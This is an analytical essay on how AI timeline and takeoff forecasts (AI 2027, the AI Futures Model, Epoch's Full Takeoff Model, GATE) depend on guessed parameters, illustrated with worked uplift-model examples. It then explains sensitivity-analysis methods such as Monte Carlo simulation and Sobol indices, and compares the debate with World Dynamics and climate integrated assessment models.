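A forecaster can choose a plausible doubling time that makes the three-parameter uplift model confirm the date they already expected. Kokotajlo's values of 2 today and 20 at the milestone put an Automated Coder 4.25 doubling times away. A forecaster who expects that milestone in December 2028, 28 months after the model's starting point, gets that date with a doubling time of 6.6 months, while a colleague who expects it in November 2027 needs 3.5 months. Both values are defensible, since the corrected Anthropic surveys gave 3.5 months and METR's survey of technical workers gave seven.

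Modellers can tune parameters towards the result they expect without meaning to. They look for mistakes and change doubtful inputs when a model gives a surprising date, but stop looking when it gives the date they expected, even though the inputs may be just as doubtful. Lifland wrote of the AI 2027 timelines model that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his beliefs, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

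The timelines model also influenced Kokotajlo's own forecast. By his account, the team first set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median forecast for artificial general intelligence, which he based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The team then wrote the scenario and the supporting research in parallel, using the timelines model mostly as a sanity check. The later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but by then a rewrite would have taken too long, and the team still considered 2027 plausible. Readers who assumed that the model had generated the scenario's dates were therefore wrong.

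Checking outputs against common sense is still useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recommends playing with a model until it gives a stupid result and then finding out why. The run that started from 15 nanoseconds was a test of this kind. A correction made after such a test is sound if the modeller can justify it without referring to the output.

### Anchoring on a round number

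Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers. Round numbers are convenient anchors, such as the 10% shortening of doublings in AI 2027. After a modeller has considered 10%, values like 8% and 12% seem like natural alternatives, while 1% and 30% seem extreme. Lifland later chose a median of 8% for a similar parameter in a different model, but an outsider can't tell whether that reflects a stable judgement or anchoring on the earlier 10%.

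A calculated figure can be an anchor too. Kokotajlo started from the corrected doubling time of 3.5 months and raised it to five, an increase of about 43%. If he had started from the survey that gave 4.8 months and raised it by the same proportion, he would have used 6.9 months, and the simple model would have put the milestone in January 2029 instead of May 2028. He might have adjusted less from the higher start, since he was partly deferring to colleagues who thought the doubling time was longer. But people typically adjust too little from an anchor, so the choice of survey probably still matters.

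Rounding matters less. If Kokotajlo had used 1.7 instead of 2 for today's uplift, the wait would have been less than three months longer. Readers can at least tell that a round number is rough. Halstead's research-taste values of 2.69 and 4.35 look more like measurements than Kokotajlo's 3 and 4, but they are judgements too.

### Multiplying reasonable guesses

A modeller who checks each input separately can approve all of them and still get a badly wrong result. Kokotajlo's inputs to the simple uplift model give a wait of 21 months. The table starts from those inputs and changes them by amounts few people would call unreasonable.

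| Input changed | Faster value | Wait | Slower value | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 months | 17 months | 6 months | 25 months |
| Uplift today | 2.5 | 18 months | 1.7 | 24 months |
| Uplift at the milestone | 15 | 19 months | 30 | 24 months |
| All three | as above | 13 months | as above | 32 months |

No single change moves the date by more than about four months from the central case, but together the changes move it to as early as September 2027 or as late as April 2029.

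If the errors in the inputs are independent, they partly cancel. If the shifts in the table are typical errors, the combined error is about six months in either direction when they are independent, and about ten months when they all shift the result in the same direction. One person's errors often shift it in the same direction. Someone impressed by the latest systems will tend to think that uplift is already high, that it is growing fast and that a full replacement for programmers doesn't need much more of it.

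Errors grow faster in models that multiply or divide one guess by another. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, halving the human research time and doubling the speed-up from AI cuts the duration to a quarter. Guesses such as 19 or 95 years of human work are so uncertain that neither change would look strange.

### Three methods, one forecaster

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its three methods of forecasting when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave very similar results. The team called this surprising and "somewhat encouraging" for the robustness of its forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He said he had guessed the parameters and used the model to calculate the dates, rather than working out the dates in his head. He took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

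The authors say in a footnote that they did their best not to look at results while choosing parameters, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They add that Lifland did see the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how far the methods share their errors. If each has the same typical error and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging three methods is as good as averaging

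3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, that is three. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1.5, and at ρ = 0.8 it is 1.15, so the second and third methods add almost nothing. A high correlation also makes agreement likely whether or not the shared answer is correct.

Nobody has measured ρ here, but there are several reasons to think it is high. Each method only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and all of them share the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for research progress. More than one method also uses the capability index, because the revenue curve is a function of it and Kokotajlo used Anthropic's version to correct the uplift doubling time. Above all, one person supplied the guesses. For time horizons and revenue, he had to choose a milestone level that no past case can confirm, and the choice of level can produce almost any date.

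He also knew what the horizon method had recently implied. In its previous update, the AI Futures Project had reported that his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The uplift values he chose a few months later give May 2028. The dates would agree if both methods were accurate, but also if a forecaster who had already settled on mid-2028 found the values that lead there more plausible. Choosing values without looking at the output only partly protects against the second possibility, because it is easy to add up roughly four doublings of five months each.

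Still, the agreement is some evidence against a gross error in any one of the data series, because METR's tasks, surveys of Anthropic's staff and company accounts are different measurements with different flaws. If revenue had been growing threefold a year instead of tenfold, it would have been hard to choose a believable revenue threshold that gave 2028. But the agreement isn't evidence against an error that the methods share. A commenter on the AI 2027 forecast warned about this in 2025, suggesting that convergence among AI forecasts might only reflect a common assumption about which variables matter.

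Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which stretches the AI 2027 timetable to match the observed pace of progress. The calculation starts in April 2025 and divides the scenario's remaining 1.75 years by the pace:

2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2027.6

At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. Kokotajlo added that a pace of 60% would give early 2028, and called this another interesting convergence. But 60% is below the project's own assessment of 70–90%, which gives dates between early and late 2027. The method also depends on the scenario's original date, which came largely from Kokotajlo's judgement. In the end he took the model's forecast, made it slightly more confident and moved it one month earlier.

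His co-authors had the same methods but adjusted in the other direction, towards later dates. Halstead thought the model too confident, and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, choosing 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. When a reader observed that his and Kokotajlo's forecasts for expert-level AI had not converged over time, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If people who share the methods continue to disagree, agreement between the methods when one person applies them is weaker evidence.

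### "Might as well draw the graph by hand"

The most serious objection to such models is that the calculation adds nothing to the guesses. A commenter on titotal's critique on the forum LessWrong argued that modellers "might as well draw the graph by hand" if they pick the function and set its parameters by intuition, and the results are very sensitive to those parameters. The commenter gave weight to the intuitions of forecasters with a good record, but objected that readers mistook those intuitions for a straightforward extension of measured trends.

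Lifland accepted part of this. He had thought it obvious that any such forecast depends on intuitive estimates, and had not thought of adding a prominent warning. When the commenter raised the matter, he hesitated, fearing that a warning would make many readers dismiss the model as useless. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. The warning appeared several months later.

The objection is right that if the inputs are guesses, the output can't be better supported than they are, however many equations connect them. It is less convincing as an argument against writing the equations down. Because AI 2027 used an explicit formula, titotal could run it backwards and find that it contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs about recent progress. Readers can also change one assumption in a formula and see how the output changes, which they couldn't do with a hand-drawn curve.

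### The case for publishing a flawed model

Lifland argued first that publishing the model showed where the AI 2027 dates came from and let people like titotal criticise them. He also argued that modellers do better to estimate an important effect without data than to leave it out, and that they should adjust a statistical fit when they know something the data don't contain. One input was the date when AI would reach a target score on the RE-Bench research tasks. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran to January 2031 and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. Lifland acknowledged that the write-up should have made such adjustments clear.

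He and Kokotajlo considered their model the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal declined because he thought any alternative would probably also be shaky and would only encourage overconfidence. He preferred plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who works on AI governance accepted titotal's technical criticisms but doubted that any plan works well whether AI progress is fast or slow. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years might join the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work badly in both cases. The writer also argued that doing nothing is a bet on slow progress, and that most people who act on a short forecast, for example by saving less for a few years, lose little if it is wrong.

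Mowshowitz made a similar argument. He thought titotal, a physicist, was applying the standards of physics to a question that doesn't allow them. People have to make decisions anyway, he argued, and without a model they would use made-up numbers or none. He thought a model still has to reach some minimum quality, and that this one did. He wanted more uncertainty in the parameters and a simpler structure that kept guesses about distant bottlenecks out of the final calculation. He concluded that the criticisms affected how soon the scenario might happen, not whether it was plausible.

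These defences support some uses of the model much better than others. A government deciding whether to prepare at all for an Automated Coder before 2030 only needs to know that the probability isn't negligible, and a rough model can help to show that. A choice that depends on whether the median is 2028 or 2031 needs more precision than guessed inputs can supply, even if people have to make that choice anyway.

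### World Dynamics

Economists had this dispute half a century ago. In *World Dynamics* (1971), Jay Forrester of MIT simulated the world's population, economy and environment. He assumed that life on Earth has limits, such as space and resources, and concluded that exponential economic growth could not continue forever. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used the same approach and was more widely read.

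In a 1973 paper called "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", William Nordhaus objected that not one relationship or variable in Forrester's model came from data or empirical studies. Forrester had chosen curves that seemed sensible to him, and the computer had worked out their consequences. Nordhaus (1992) later attributed the eager reception of *The Limits to Growth* partly to the worries of the time, such as population growth, pollution and, soon afterwards, oil prices. Readers can also find a model plausible because it confirms what they already fear.

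Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had complained that 90% of his reviewers misunderstood his book or refused to face its issues, and Forrester, asked about this in an interview printed in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), felt much the same about the reviews of *World Dynamics*. Ugo Bardi writes in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011) that Nordhaus's attack targeted Forrester's book but broadly included the work behind *The Limits to Growth* too. Calibrating such models on historical data would have answered part of Nordhaus's objection, but it would not have shown that the parameters were right, because different sets of parameters can reproduce the same past and then produce diverging predictions.

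Another defence is that Forrester mainly wanted to encourage an open debate about the long-term future, according to *The World Model Controversy* (2005). A model with invented curves can do that, as long as its makers don't claim more for it. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, an assessment for RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows generally did overstate the case for their model. AI 2027 was similarly meant to get people to think concretely about a fast takeoff. The exact year hardly matters for that purpose, but much of the public discussion was about the year.

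### Climate-economy models

Nordhaus later built one of the first integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with an economic one. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Forty years after Nordhaus attacked Forrester, Pindyck (2013) made a similar charge against integrated assessment models in *Climate Change Policy*. He called them "close to useless" for policy analysis, because modellers can choose inputs that give almost any result, and what counts as a reasonable input "is very much in the eye of the modeler".

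His clearest example is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present value. In the simplest version it is

R = δ + η · g

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, δ is the rate at which society discounts the welfare of later generations, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ near zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data and chose 1.5% and 2. With consumption growing by 2% a year, Stern's rate is 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is then worth $138 today by Stern's rate and less than $5 by Nordhaus's.

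Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, and Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. They also made different assumptions about abatement costs, warming and damage. Pindyck argues that either would have reached the other's conclusion with the other's inputs. A US government working group chose a discount rate of 3%, in the middle of the range, without deciding whether it was correct. Its central estimate was $21 a ton, which it later raised to $33.

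Pindyck finds the same weakness in the climate physics. How much the planet warms depends on feedback loops whose strength is largely unknown and may be unknowable for the foreseeable future. Takeoff models have a similar problem with r. Pindyck credits Nordhaus's early model with helping economists understand how the parts of the problem fit together, even where it lacked empirical support. But he rejects going from that understanding to a figure for policy, because the figure gives the impression of knowledge that nobody has. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), he also argues that replacing single guesses with guessed probability distributions would not help.

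Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, defended the models by comparing them with five other approaches, including expert judgement. They found that each alternative failed several of their criteria for an official estimate, which included showing where further research would help most and not seeming arbitrary to courts. They argued that regulators need a number other than zero and should treat it as the current result of a process that keeps producing better estimates. According to Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, Pindyck's criticisms are important but don't justify all his conclusions, which opponents of climate policy have misinterpreted. A bad estimate of climate damage isn't evidence that the damage is small, and the same reasoning applies to AI, where flaws in a model that predicts an early takeoff aren't evidence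 that takeoff will come late.

After the dispute, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) still describes the models as crucial tools and reviews newer ways of handling their uncertainties. The defence of these models only partly applies to takeoff models. A regulator weighing the costs and benefits of a rule has to put some price on carbon, but few decisions about AI require a single date. Metcalf and Stock also tested their claim that integrated assessment models were the best tool by comparing them with named alternatives, which the defenders of AI 2027 did not do.

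### Better ways to use judgement

A forecaster can begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to provide a first estimate. To judge how long a four-month doubling time will last, for example, the forecaster could collect earlier bursts of fast growth in computing and other technologies, count how many continued for another two years, and only then consider how AI differs. The estimate is then based on past cases instead of the first number that comes to mind. Choosing the cases still requires judgement. One participant in the AI 2027 debate asked why the relevant history should begin with recent systems and not with the logic-based AI of the 1960s. Forecasters can try several reference classes and report how much the estimate changes.

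Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting judgements from several people. The organiser first defines the quantity precisely enough that everyone answers the same question, such as "the time in which coding uplift minus one doubles at the leading company, measured over the next 12 months". Each expert answers alone and in writing, giving a low and a high value before a central one, which reduces anchoring on a single number. The experts then read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Some organisers also ask test questions whose answers they know, and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence implies. But experts who do well on questions about next year's benchmarks may not do as well on a milestone that nobody has seen.

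Expert estimates of a model's parameters can't fix flaws in the model itself. The AI 2027 team asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate parameter values, but did not specifically ask them to review the modelling choices. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. An organiser therefore has to ask experts about the equations as well as the inputs.

Modellers can guard against tuning by fixing their ranges and recording their reasons before they run the model. They can then publish the dated record with the results. If they change an input afterwards, they can report the forecast with both values. The AI Futures Project took a step in this direction by trying not to look at results, and readers can use its footnote about Lifland to discount his uplift values. A stricter method comes from particle physics, where researchers sometimes add a secret offset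 to a result and remove it only when the analysis is final. A colleague could shift every forecast date by a secret number of months until all the modellers had submitted their parameters.

Giving each author a separate parameter set shows how much a forecast depends on who made it, which a single averaged set would hide. In AI 2027's timelines model, the FutureSearch forecasters' values gave a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's gave 2027 or 2028. The August 2026 model also has separate parameters for Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who each weight the three methods differently.

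The authors influence each other, so their parameter sets are not independent. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, which delays an Automated Coder by about six months in the simple model. Deferring to them may well improve his own forecast, but anyone who averages it with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice. Authors can avoid this by publishing the values they chose both before and after consulting their colleagues.

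## Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure and measuring how much the output changes. It shows which inputs and assumptions affect the forecast most, though not whether they are right. Researchers can then see where better data would help most, and readers can see which assumptions are worth arguing about.

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the modeller first runs the model with every input at its central value. They then run it with one input at a low value and again with that input at a high value, and return the input to its central value before moving on to the next. This takes seven runs for three inputs, and would take 67 for the 33 inputs in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model.

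The three-parameter uplift model can be worked through by hand, and its central values give a wait of 21 months for an Automated Coder. The ranges below are wider than the small changes considered earlier and cover most of the published estimates. An uplift of 1.2 is close to the result for returning developers in METR's follow-up trial, and 4 is the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. The doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months also come from surveys. The milestone uplift of 32 is the median in the full AI Futures Model when an Automated Coder arrives, and 10 is half of Kokotajlo's value.

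| Input | Central value | Faster value | Wait | Slower value | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 2 | 4 | 13 months | 1.2 | 33 months |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 5 months | 3.5 months | 15 months | 7 months | 30 months |
| Uplift at the milestone | 20 | 10 | 16 months | 32 | 25 months |

Varying today's uplift across its range moves the date by 20 months. Doing the same with the doubling time moves it by 15 months, and with the milestone by nine. By this test, a better measurement of today's uplift would do the most to narrow the range of dates.

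The effect of changing an input can depend on its starting value. Raising today's uplift from 2 to 2.1 shortens the wait by 0.7 months, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 shortens it by 2.9 months. A modeller who tested only small changes around the central value would underestimate how much this input matters if uplift is actually low.

An input's effect can also depend on the values of the other inputs, which changing one at a time can't show. The next table shows the result of changing several inputs together, compared with the sum of their separate effects.

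| Inputs changed | Wait predicted by adding the effects | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today 1.2, doubling time 7 months | 41 months | 46 months |
| Uplift today 1.2, milestone 32 | 36 months | 36 months |
| All three at their slower values | 45 months | 51 months |
| All three at their faster values | 2 months | 6 months |

The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each. Lowering today's uplift to 1.2 adds 2.3 doublings, which take five months each at the central doubling time but seven if the doubling time has also risen. The two extra months on each of these 2.3 doublings account for the difference between 41 and 46 months. Today's uplift and the milestone don't interact, because both affect only the number of doublings.

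Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010). Suppose each input can vary between −1 and 1. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, but the tested points all lie on a cross inside the largest circle that fits in the square. The circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the corresponding sphere fills 52% of the cube, and with ten inputs it fills 0.25% of the space. Nearly all combinations then lie outside the sphere, in corners where several inputs are far from their central values at once. If the inputs' effects simply add up, the modeller can predict the results for these combinations from the tested points, but checking whether they add up requires testing some of the combinations.

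### Monte Carlo simulation

Testing every combination of input values quickly becomes impossible, since two values for each of 33 inputs already give 8.6 billion combinations. A Monte Carlo simulation instead runs the model on a random sample of combinations, drawing each input from its stated distribution.

Suppose each run of the uplift model draws the doubling time uniformly between 3.5 and 7 months, and draws the part of uplift above 1, both today and at the milestone, uniformly on a logarithmic scale across its range. The median wait is then 22 months, and the middle 80% of runs lie between 13 and 35 months. This is narrower than the range of 6 to 51 months in the table of combinations, because the three inputs rarely all take extreme values that change the wait in the same direction.

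With these distributions, the standard deviation of the wait is eight months. The standard error of the average of n runs is the standard deviation divided by √n, so 10,000 runs estimate the average to within about a tenth of a month. More runs reduce this error, but they don't correct errors in the distributions themselves.

### Sobol indices

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the output is, and variance-based indices divide that uncertainty among the inputs. The usual ones take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the output and Xᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index is

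Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the first-order sensitivity index of an input Xᵢ, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. An index of 0.3 means that learning the true value of Xᵢ would reduce the variance of Y by 30% on average.

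The first-order index leaves out interactions, so modellers also calculate a total index:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total index Tᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew every input except Xᵢ. The difference between Tᵢ and the first-order index Sᵢ measures how much Xᵢ matters through interactions with other inputs. If an input's total index is close to zero, the modeller can fix it at any value in its range with almost no effect on the model's output.

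In the uplift model, the number of doublings averages 4.43, so with the doubling time fixed at T, the average wait is 4.43 · T. The variance of T is 1.02, so the numerator of the doubling time's index is 4.43² · 1.02, or 20. Dividing by the variance of the wait, 64, gives an index of 31%. The last column below repeats the calculation with a narrower range for today's uplift, 1.7 to 2.5.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | First-order index with the narrower range |
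|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 55% | 57% | 10% |
| Doubling time | 31% | 34% | 61% |
| Uplift at the milestone | 11% | 12% | 27% |

Interactions account for only about 2.5% of the variance here, although they add almost five months to the wait in one of the combinations tested above. They matter mostly when several inputs are extreme, which is rare in a random sample. A forecaster can therefore ignore them when mainly interested in the median, but not when estimating how late an Automated Coder could arrive.

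The last column shows that the ranking depends on the input ranges. Narrowing the range for today's uplift turns it from the most important input into the least important, though the model's equation hasn't changed. This happens because a sensitivity index combines how strongly the output responds to an input with how uncertain the modeller says the input is. If a modeller is overconfident about an input, the analysis will wrongly show that the input hardly matters.

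The indices also take many more runs. Saltelli's standard method estimates both indices for k inputs with n · (k + 2) runs, where n is the size of the base sample. With n = 1,000, that is 5,000 runs for the uplift model and 35,000 for a model with 33 inputs.

### What modellers have published

For the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI published four sets of results on an interactive website. The first is the Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 samples described earlier. The second repeats it with a more aggressive distribution for the computation needed to automate all tasks, to test how much the results depend on that guess. The third compares several complete scenarios side by side, and the fourth ranks the parameters by importance in what Epoch calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The parameters ranked highest are the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work and the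 ratio between that and the computation needed to train AI that can do 20% of the work.

The Monte Carlo results vary widely. In a table on the website, the chance that AI can do all cognitive work reaches 10% in 2029, 50% in 2043 and 80% in 2071. The time from 20% to full automation of the economy has a median of 2.9 years, but a tenth of the values exceed 12.5 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives 2045 and 3.6 years for the same model instead of 2043 and 2.9 years, so anyone quoting these results should record which version of the inputs and code produced them.

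GATE also needs sensitivity analysis because it models a planner choosing the best investment path over many years, and the program that searches for this path can fail. Epoch AI's documentation warns that results become unreliable for some parameter values and suggests changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd. In the uplift model, by comparison, a 1% longer doubling time makes the wait 1% longer, or about six days. If a program returned an extra year instead, the modeller should suspect the program. But some models do change abruptly at a threshold, so the modeller has to find out what caused the jump. Epoch considers GATE more useful for the general pattern of automation than for exact numbers.

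The AI Futures Project ran a basic sensitivity analysis of its December 2025 model and assigned the main sliders on its website to the five inputs that most affect arrival dates and takeoff speed. The arrival date of an Automated Coder is especially sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In a note for METR, Kwa found that changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He did not endorse such strong dependence on it, because he considers time horizons too poorly defined to determine its value.

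The effect of the assumed shape of horizon growth also depends on the current growth rate. In Kokotajlo's runs, switching to exponential horizon growth delayed the median date much less if the fast recent growth continued. A single sensitivity figure would hide that difference. The shape probably matters less in the August 2026 revision, which relies mainly on uplift.

Kwa's alternative model has eight inputs and leaves out time horizons and research taste. It projects 99% automation of AI research in 2032, but Kwa built it in about 15 hours and does not put much weight on the exact date. For his sensitivity analysis, he fixed one input at a time, drew the others at random and recorded the median year. This is better than holding the others at their central values, because each result reflects many combinations of the other inputs. The method is close to the calculation behind a first-order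 Sobol index, except that it uses medians instead of averages.

The results are most sensitive to β, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find, and to the factor by which effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating half of the research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa considered growth factors from 4.5 to 67. Changing this factor alone delays the median past 2036 only if it exceeds 37, and a high β of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. The weight of human labour relative to computing power, which economists argue about a great deal, has little effect because both are growing fast in his model.

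Kwa's analysis supports a weaker claim than his conclusion, which is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. All his ranges are educated guesses, and his triangular distributions give no probability to values outside them and little to values near the ends. Someone who thinks β could well be above 1 would get more late dates from the same equations. But several of his structural assumptions are deliberately cautious. For example, AI never automates the last tasks, and one task can't substitute for another.

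In all these models, the inputs that dominate are among those that historical data don't determine.

### Changing the structure

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the numbers in the equations but uses the same equations in every run, so it leaves out uncertainty about the equations themselves, which can be large. When the AI Futures Project moved from its AI 2027 timelines model to the model of December 2025, the date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, even with every input set to Lifland's median and horizon growth accelerating in both models. The project estimated what caused the five-year difference.

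| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of AI on research before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change in the forecast came from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Three years came from correcting or extending how the model represents research. Extra runs of the old model couldn't have revealed this, because it had no input for experiment computing power and left out diminishing returns in every run. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

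The size of the delay depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. If the old model uses exponential horizon growth, its date is September 2028 and the delay is 3.25 years. The breakdown is also less exact than it looks in the table, because when changes interact, the effect of each depends on the order in which they are made. In the uplift model, lowering today's uplift to 1.2 and lengthening the doubling time to seven months together add 25 months. Lowering the uplift accounts for 12 of those months if it is done first and 16 if it is done second.

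A model's structure affects the spread of its results as well as the median. The AI 2027 takeoff model assumed that companies got no additional computing power. Nothing else could speed up progress once the feedback loop became too weak to do so, so the simulated takeoffs tended to be either very fast or very slow. The newer model includes growing computing power and gives less probability to both extremes.

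A structural assumption can also hide in a rule that fills the gaps between inputs. In the Full Takeoff Model, the user enters the computation needed to automate all cognitive tasks, C₁₀₀, and its ratio to the computation needed for 20% of them, G. The code then calculates the requirement for every other share. For 5% of tasks, it is

C₅ = C₁₀₀ / G^(9.5/7)

Davidson's central values are 10^36 operations for C₁₀₀ and 10^4 for G, so automating 20% of tasks takes 10^32 operations and automating 5% takes 10^30.6. If a modeller decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation but keeps the same view of the easier ones, they multiply both inputs by a thousand, and the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32. But the requirement for 5% falls to 10^29.5, less than a tenth of its earlier value, even though the modeller did not intend to change it. As a result, AI reaches 6% automation,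 the point at which investors in the model start to spend much more, about 2.5 years earlier.

A critic replaced the rule with one that leaves the easiest tasks alone, and this effect disappeared. The critic also tested the possibility that AI able to do 20% of cognitive work would need only one more clever algorithm to do the rest. Under that assumption, full automation came a little over a year earlier with the original rule and 3.4 years earlier with the replacement. An analyst who varied only the two inputs would have attributed the whole effect to them.

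Greenblatt raised a similar concern in his review of GATE. He questioned how the model handles falling returns as software approaches its limits, AI that gets better at research with more training, and AI that builds chip factories faster. He thought its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". If he is right, varying GATE's existing parameters can't show how much superhuman AI would change the results.

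Modellers can treat some structural choices as inputs, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with the shape of the growth curve. The AI Futures Model's website has checkboxes that switch off parts of the model, so a modeller could run the simulation with each combination and report the dates separately. These methods cover only the structures that someone has thought of and programmed.

Another test is to build a much simpler model and check whether it gives similar results. Kwa's version gives dates close to those of the model he simplified, and he considers its conclusions fairly robust to simplification. This is some evidence that the dates don't depend much on the detail about time horizons and research taste, though he borrowed many of his assumptions from the same literature.

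### Guessed distributions and correlated inputs

When the inputs are guesses, the probabilities from a Monte Carlo simulation are guesses too. If 30% of runs reach a milestone before 2030, the modeller gave a 30% probability to the combinations of inputs that produce that result. The real chance of reaching the milestone before 2030 is 30% only if the input distributions and the model's equations are right.

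Forecasters can allow for errors in the equations by adjusting the results afterwards. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data that was not included in it. He also moved the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are judgements too, but they keep readers from treating the spread of simulated dates as the full uncertainty.

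Most simulations also draw their inputs independently, even though one person's errors on different inputs are often correlated. In the uplift example, a correlation of 0.5 between uplift and growth raises the standard deviation of the wait from eight months to about 9.5, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to about six. Either correlation barely changes the median but does change the chance of a very early or very late date.

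The December 2025 AI Futures Model correlates some of its inputs, such as how fast AI improves at coding and how fast its research taste improves. This strengthens the link between an early superhuman coder and a fast takeoff, though some link would exist anyway because several inputs speed up research both before and after AI automates coding. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in AI 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo doubts this link. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

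Inputs that are reasonable in their own studies can be inconsistent when combined. Chan and colleagues use a β of 1.01 with a return to effort of 1.40. Kwa's model allows a β of up to 1 but limits the combined return to labour and computing power to between 0.8 and 1. A modeller who took the β from Chan and colleagues and the return from Kwa would assume much stronger diminishing returns than Chan and colleagues do. Standard Sobol indices don't help, because the usual way of dividing the variance assumes independent inputs.

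### When the average is infinite

An average date can be meaningless even if every distribution is reasonable. That happens with the time T* until software reaches infinity, which has an infinite average if r could be arbitrarily close to 1. The wait is inversely proportional to r − 1, and values of r just above 1 are all about equally likely, so the probability of a long wait falls slowly:

P(T* > t) ≈ c / t

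Li and colleagues derive the constant c by counting only the cases in which r exceeds 1, and it is 8.67 months under their illustrative distribution for r. The formula gives a 7.2% chance of waiting more than ten years, close to the exact figure of 7.4%, and still gives about a 3.6% chance of waiting more than 20 years. The chance falls this slowly because r is uncertain. If r is known and above 1, the average wait is finite even with random variation in when discoveries arrive.

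The average never settles because waits between t and 2t contribute c · ln 2, or six months, to it, whatever t is. If a modeller leaves out all waits beyond some cut-off, doubling the cut-off therefore adds another six months. A Monte Carlo simulation without a cut-off has the same problem, because more runs include more extreme values. Each tenfold increase in the number of runs typically raises the average by about 20 months, so an average that looks stable after 10,000 runs would typically be about 40 months higher after a million.

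Quantiles such as the median converge, but a modeller has to state which runs they include. In Li and colleagues' example, the median wait is 17 months among runs with r above 1. About a quarter of the distribution has r below 1, where software never reaches infinity. Counting those cases as infinite waits raises the median to 27 months and makes the 80th percentile "never". Similarly, 11% of Full Takeoff Model runs don't reach full automation before 2100, so any average date depends on how the modeller treats them.

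Sobol indices are also undefined here, because a quantity with an infinite average has no finite variance to divide up. The modeller can analyse a yes-or-no output instead, such as whether the milestone arrives within five years. Its variance can't exceed one quarter, so the indices always exist.

Using a finite milestone avoids much of the difficulty, because every run eventually reaches it, even when r is below 1. With the same distribution for r, the median time for software to become 100 times as efficient is 18 months, with a 90% range of six months to five years.

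## Documenting assumptions and testing them against later data

Other researchers can repeat a sensitivity analysis only if the modeller has published the equations, the code, the data, and the source of every parameter. They also need a dated record of changes to show which version produced a given forecast, and they need the model's output reported separately from any adjustment the author made to it.

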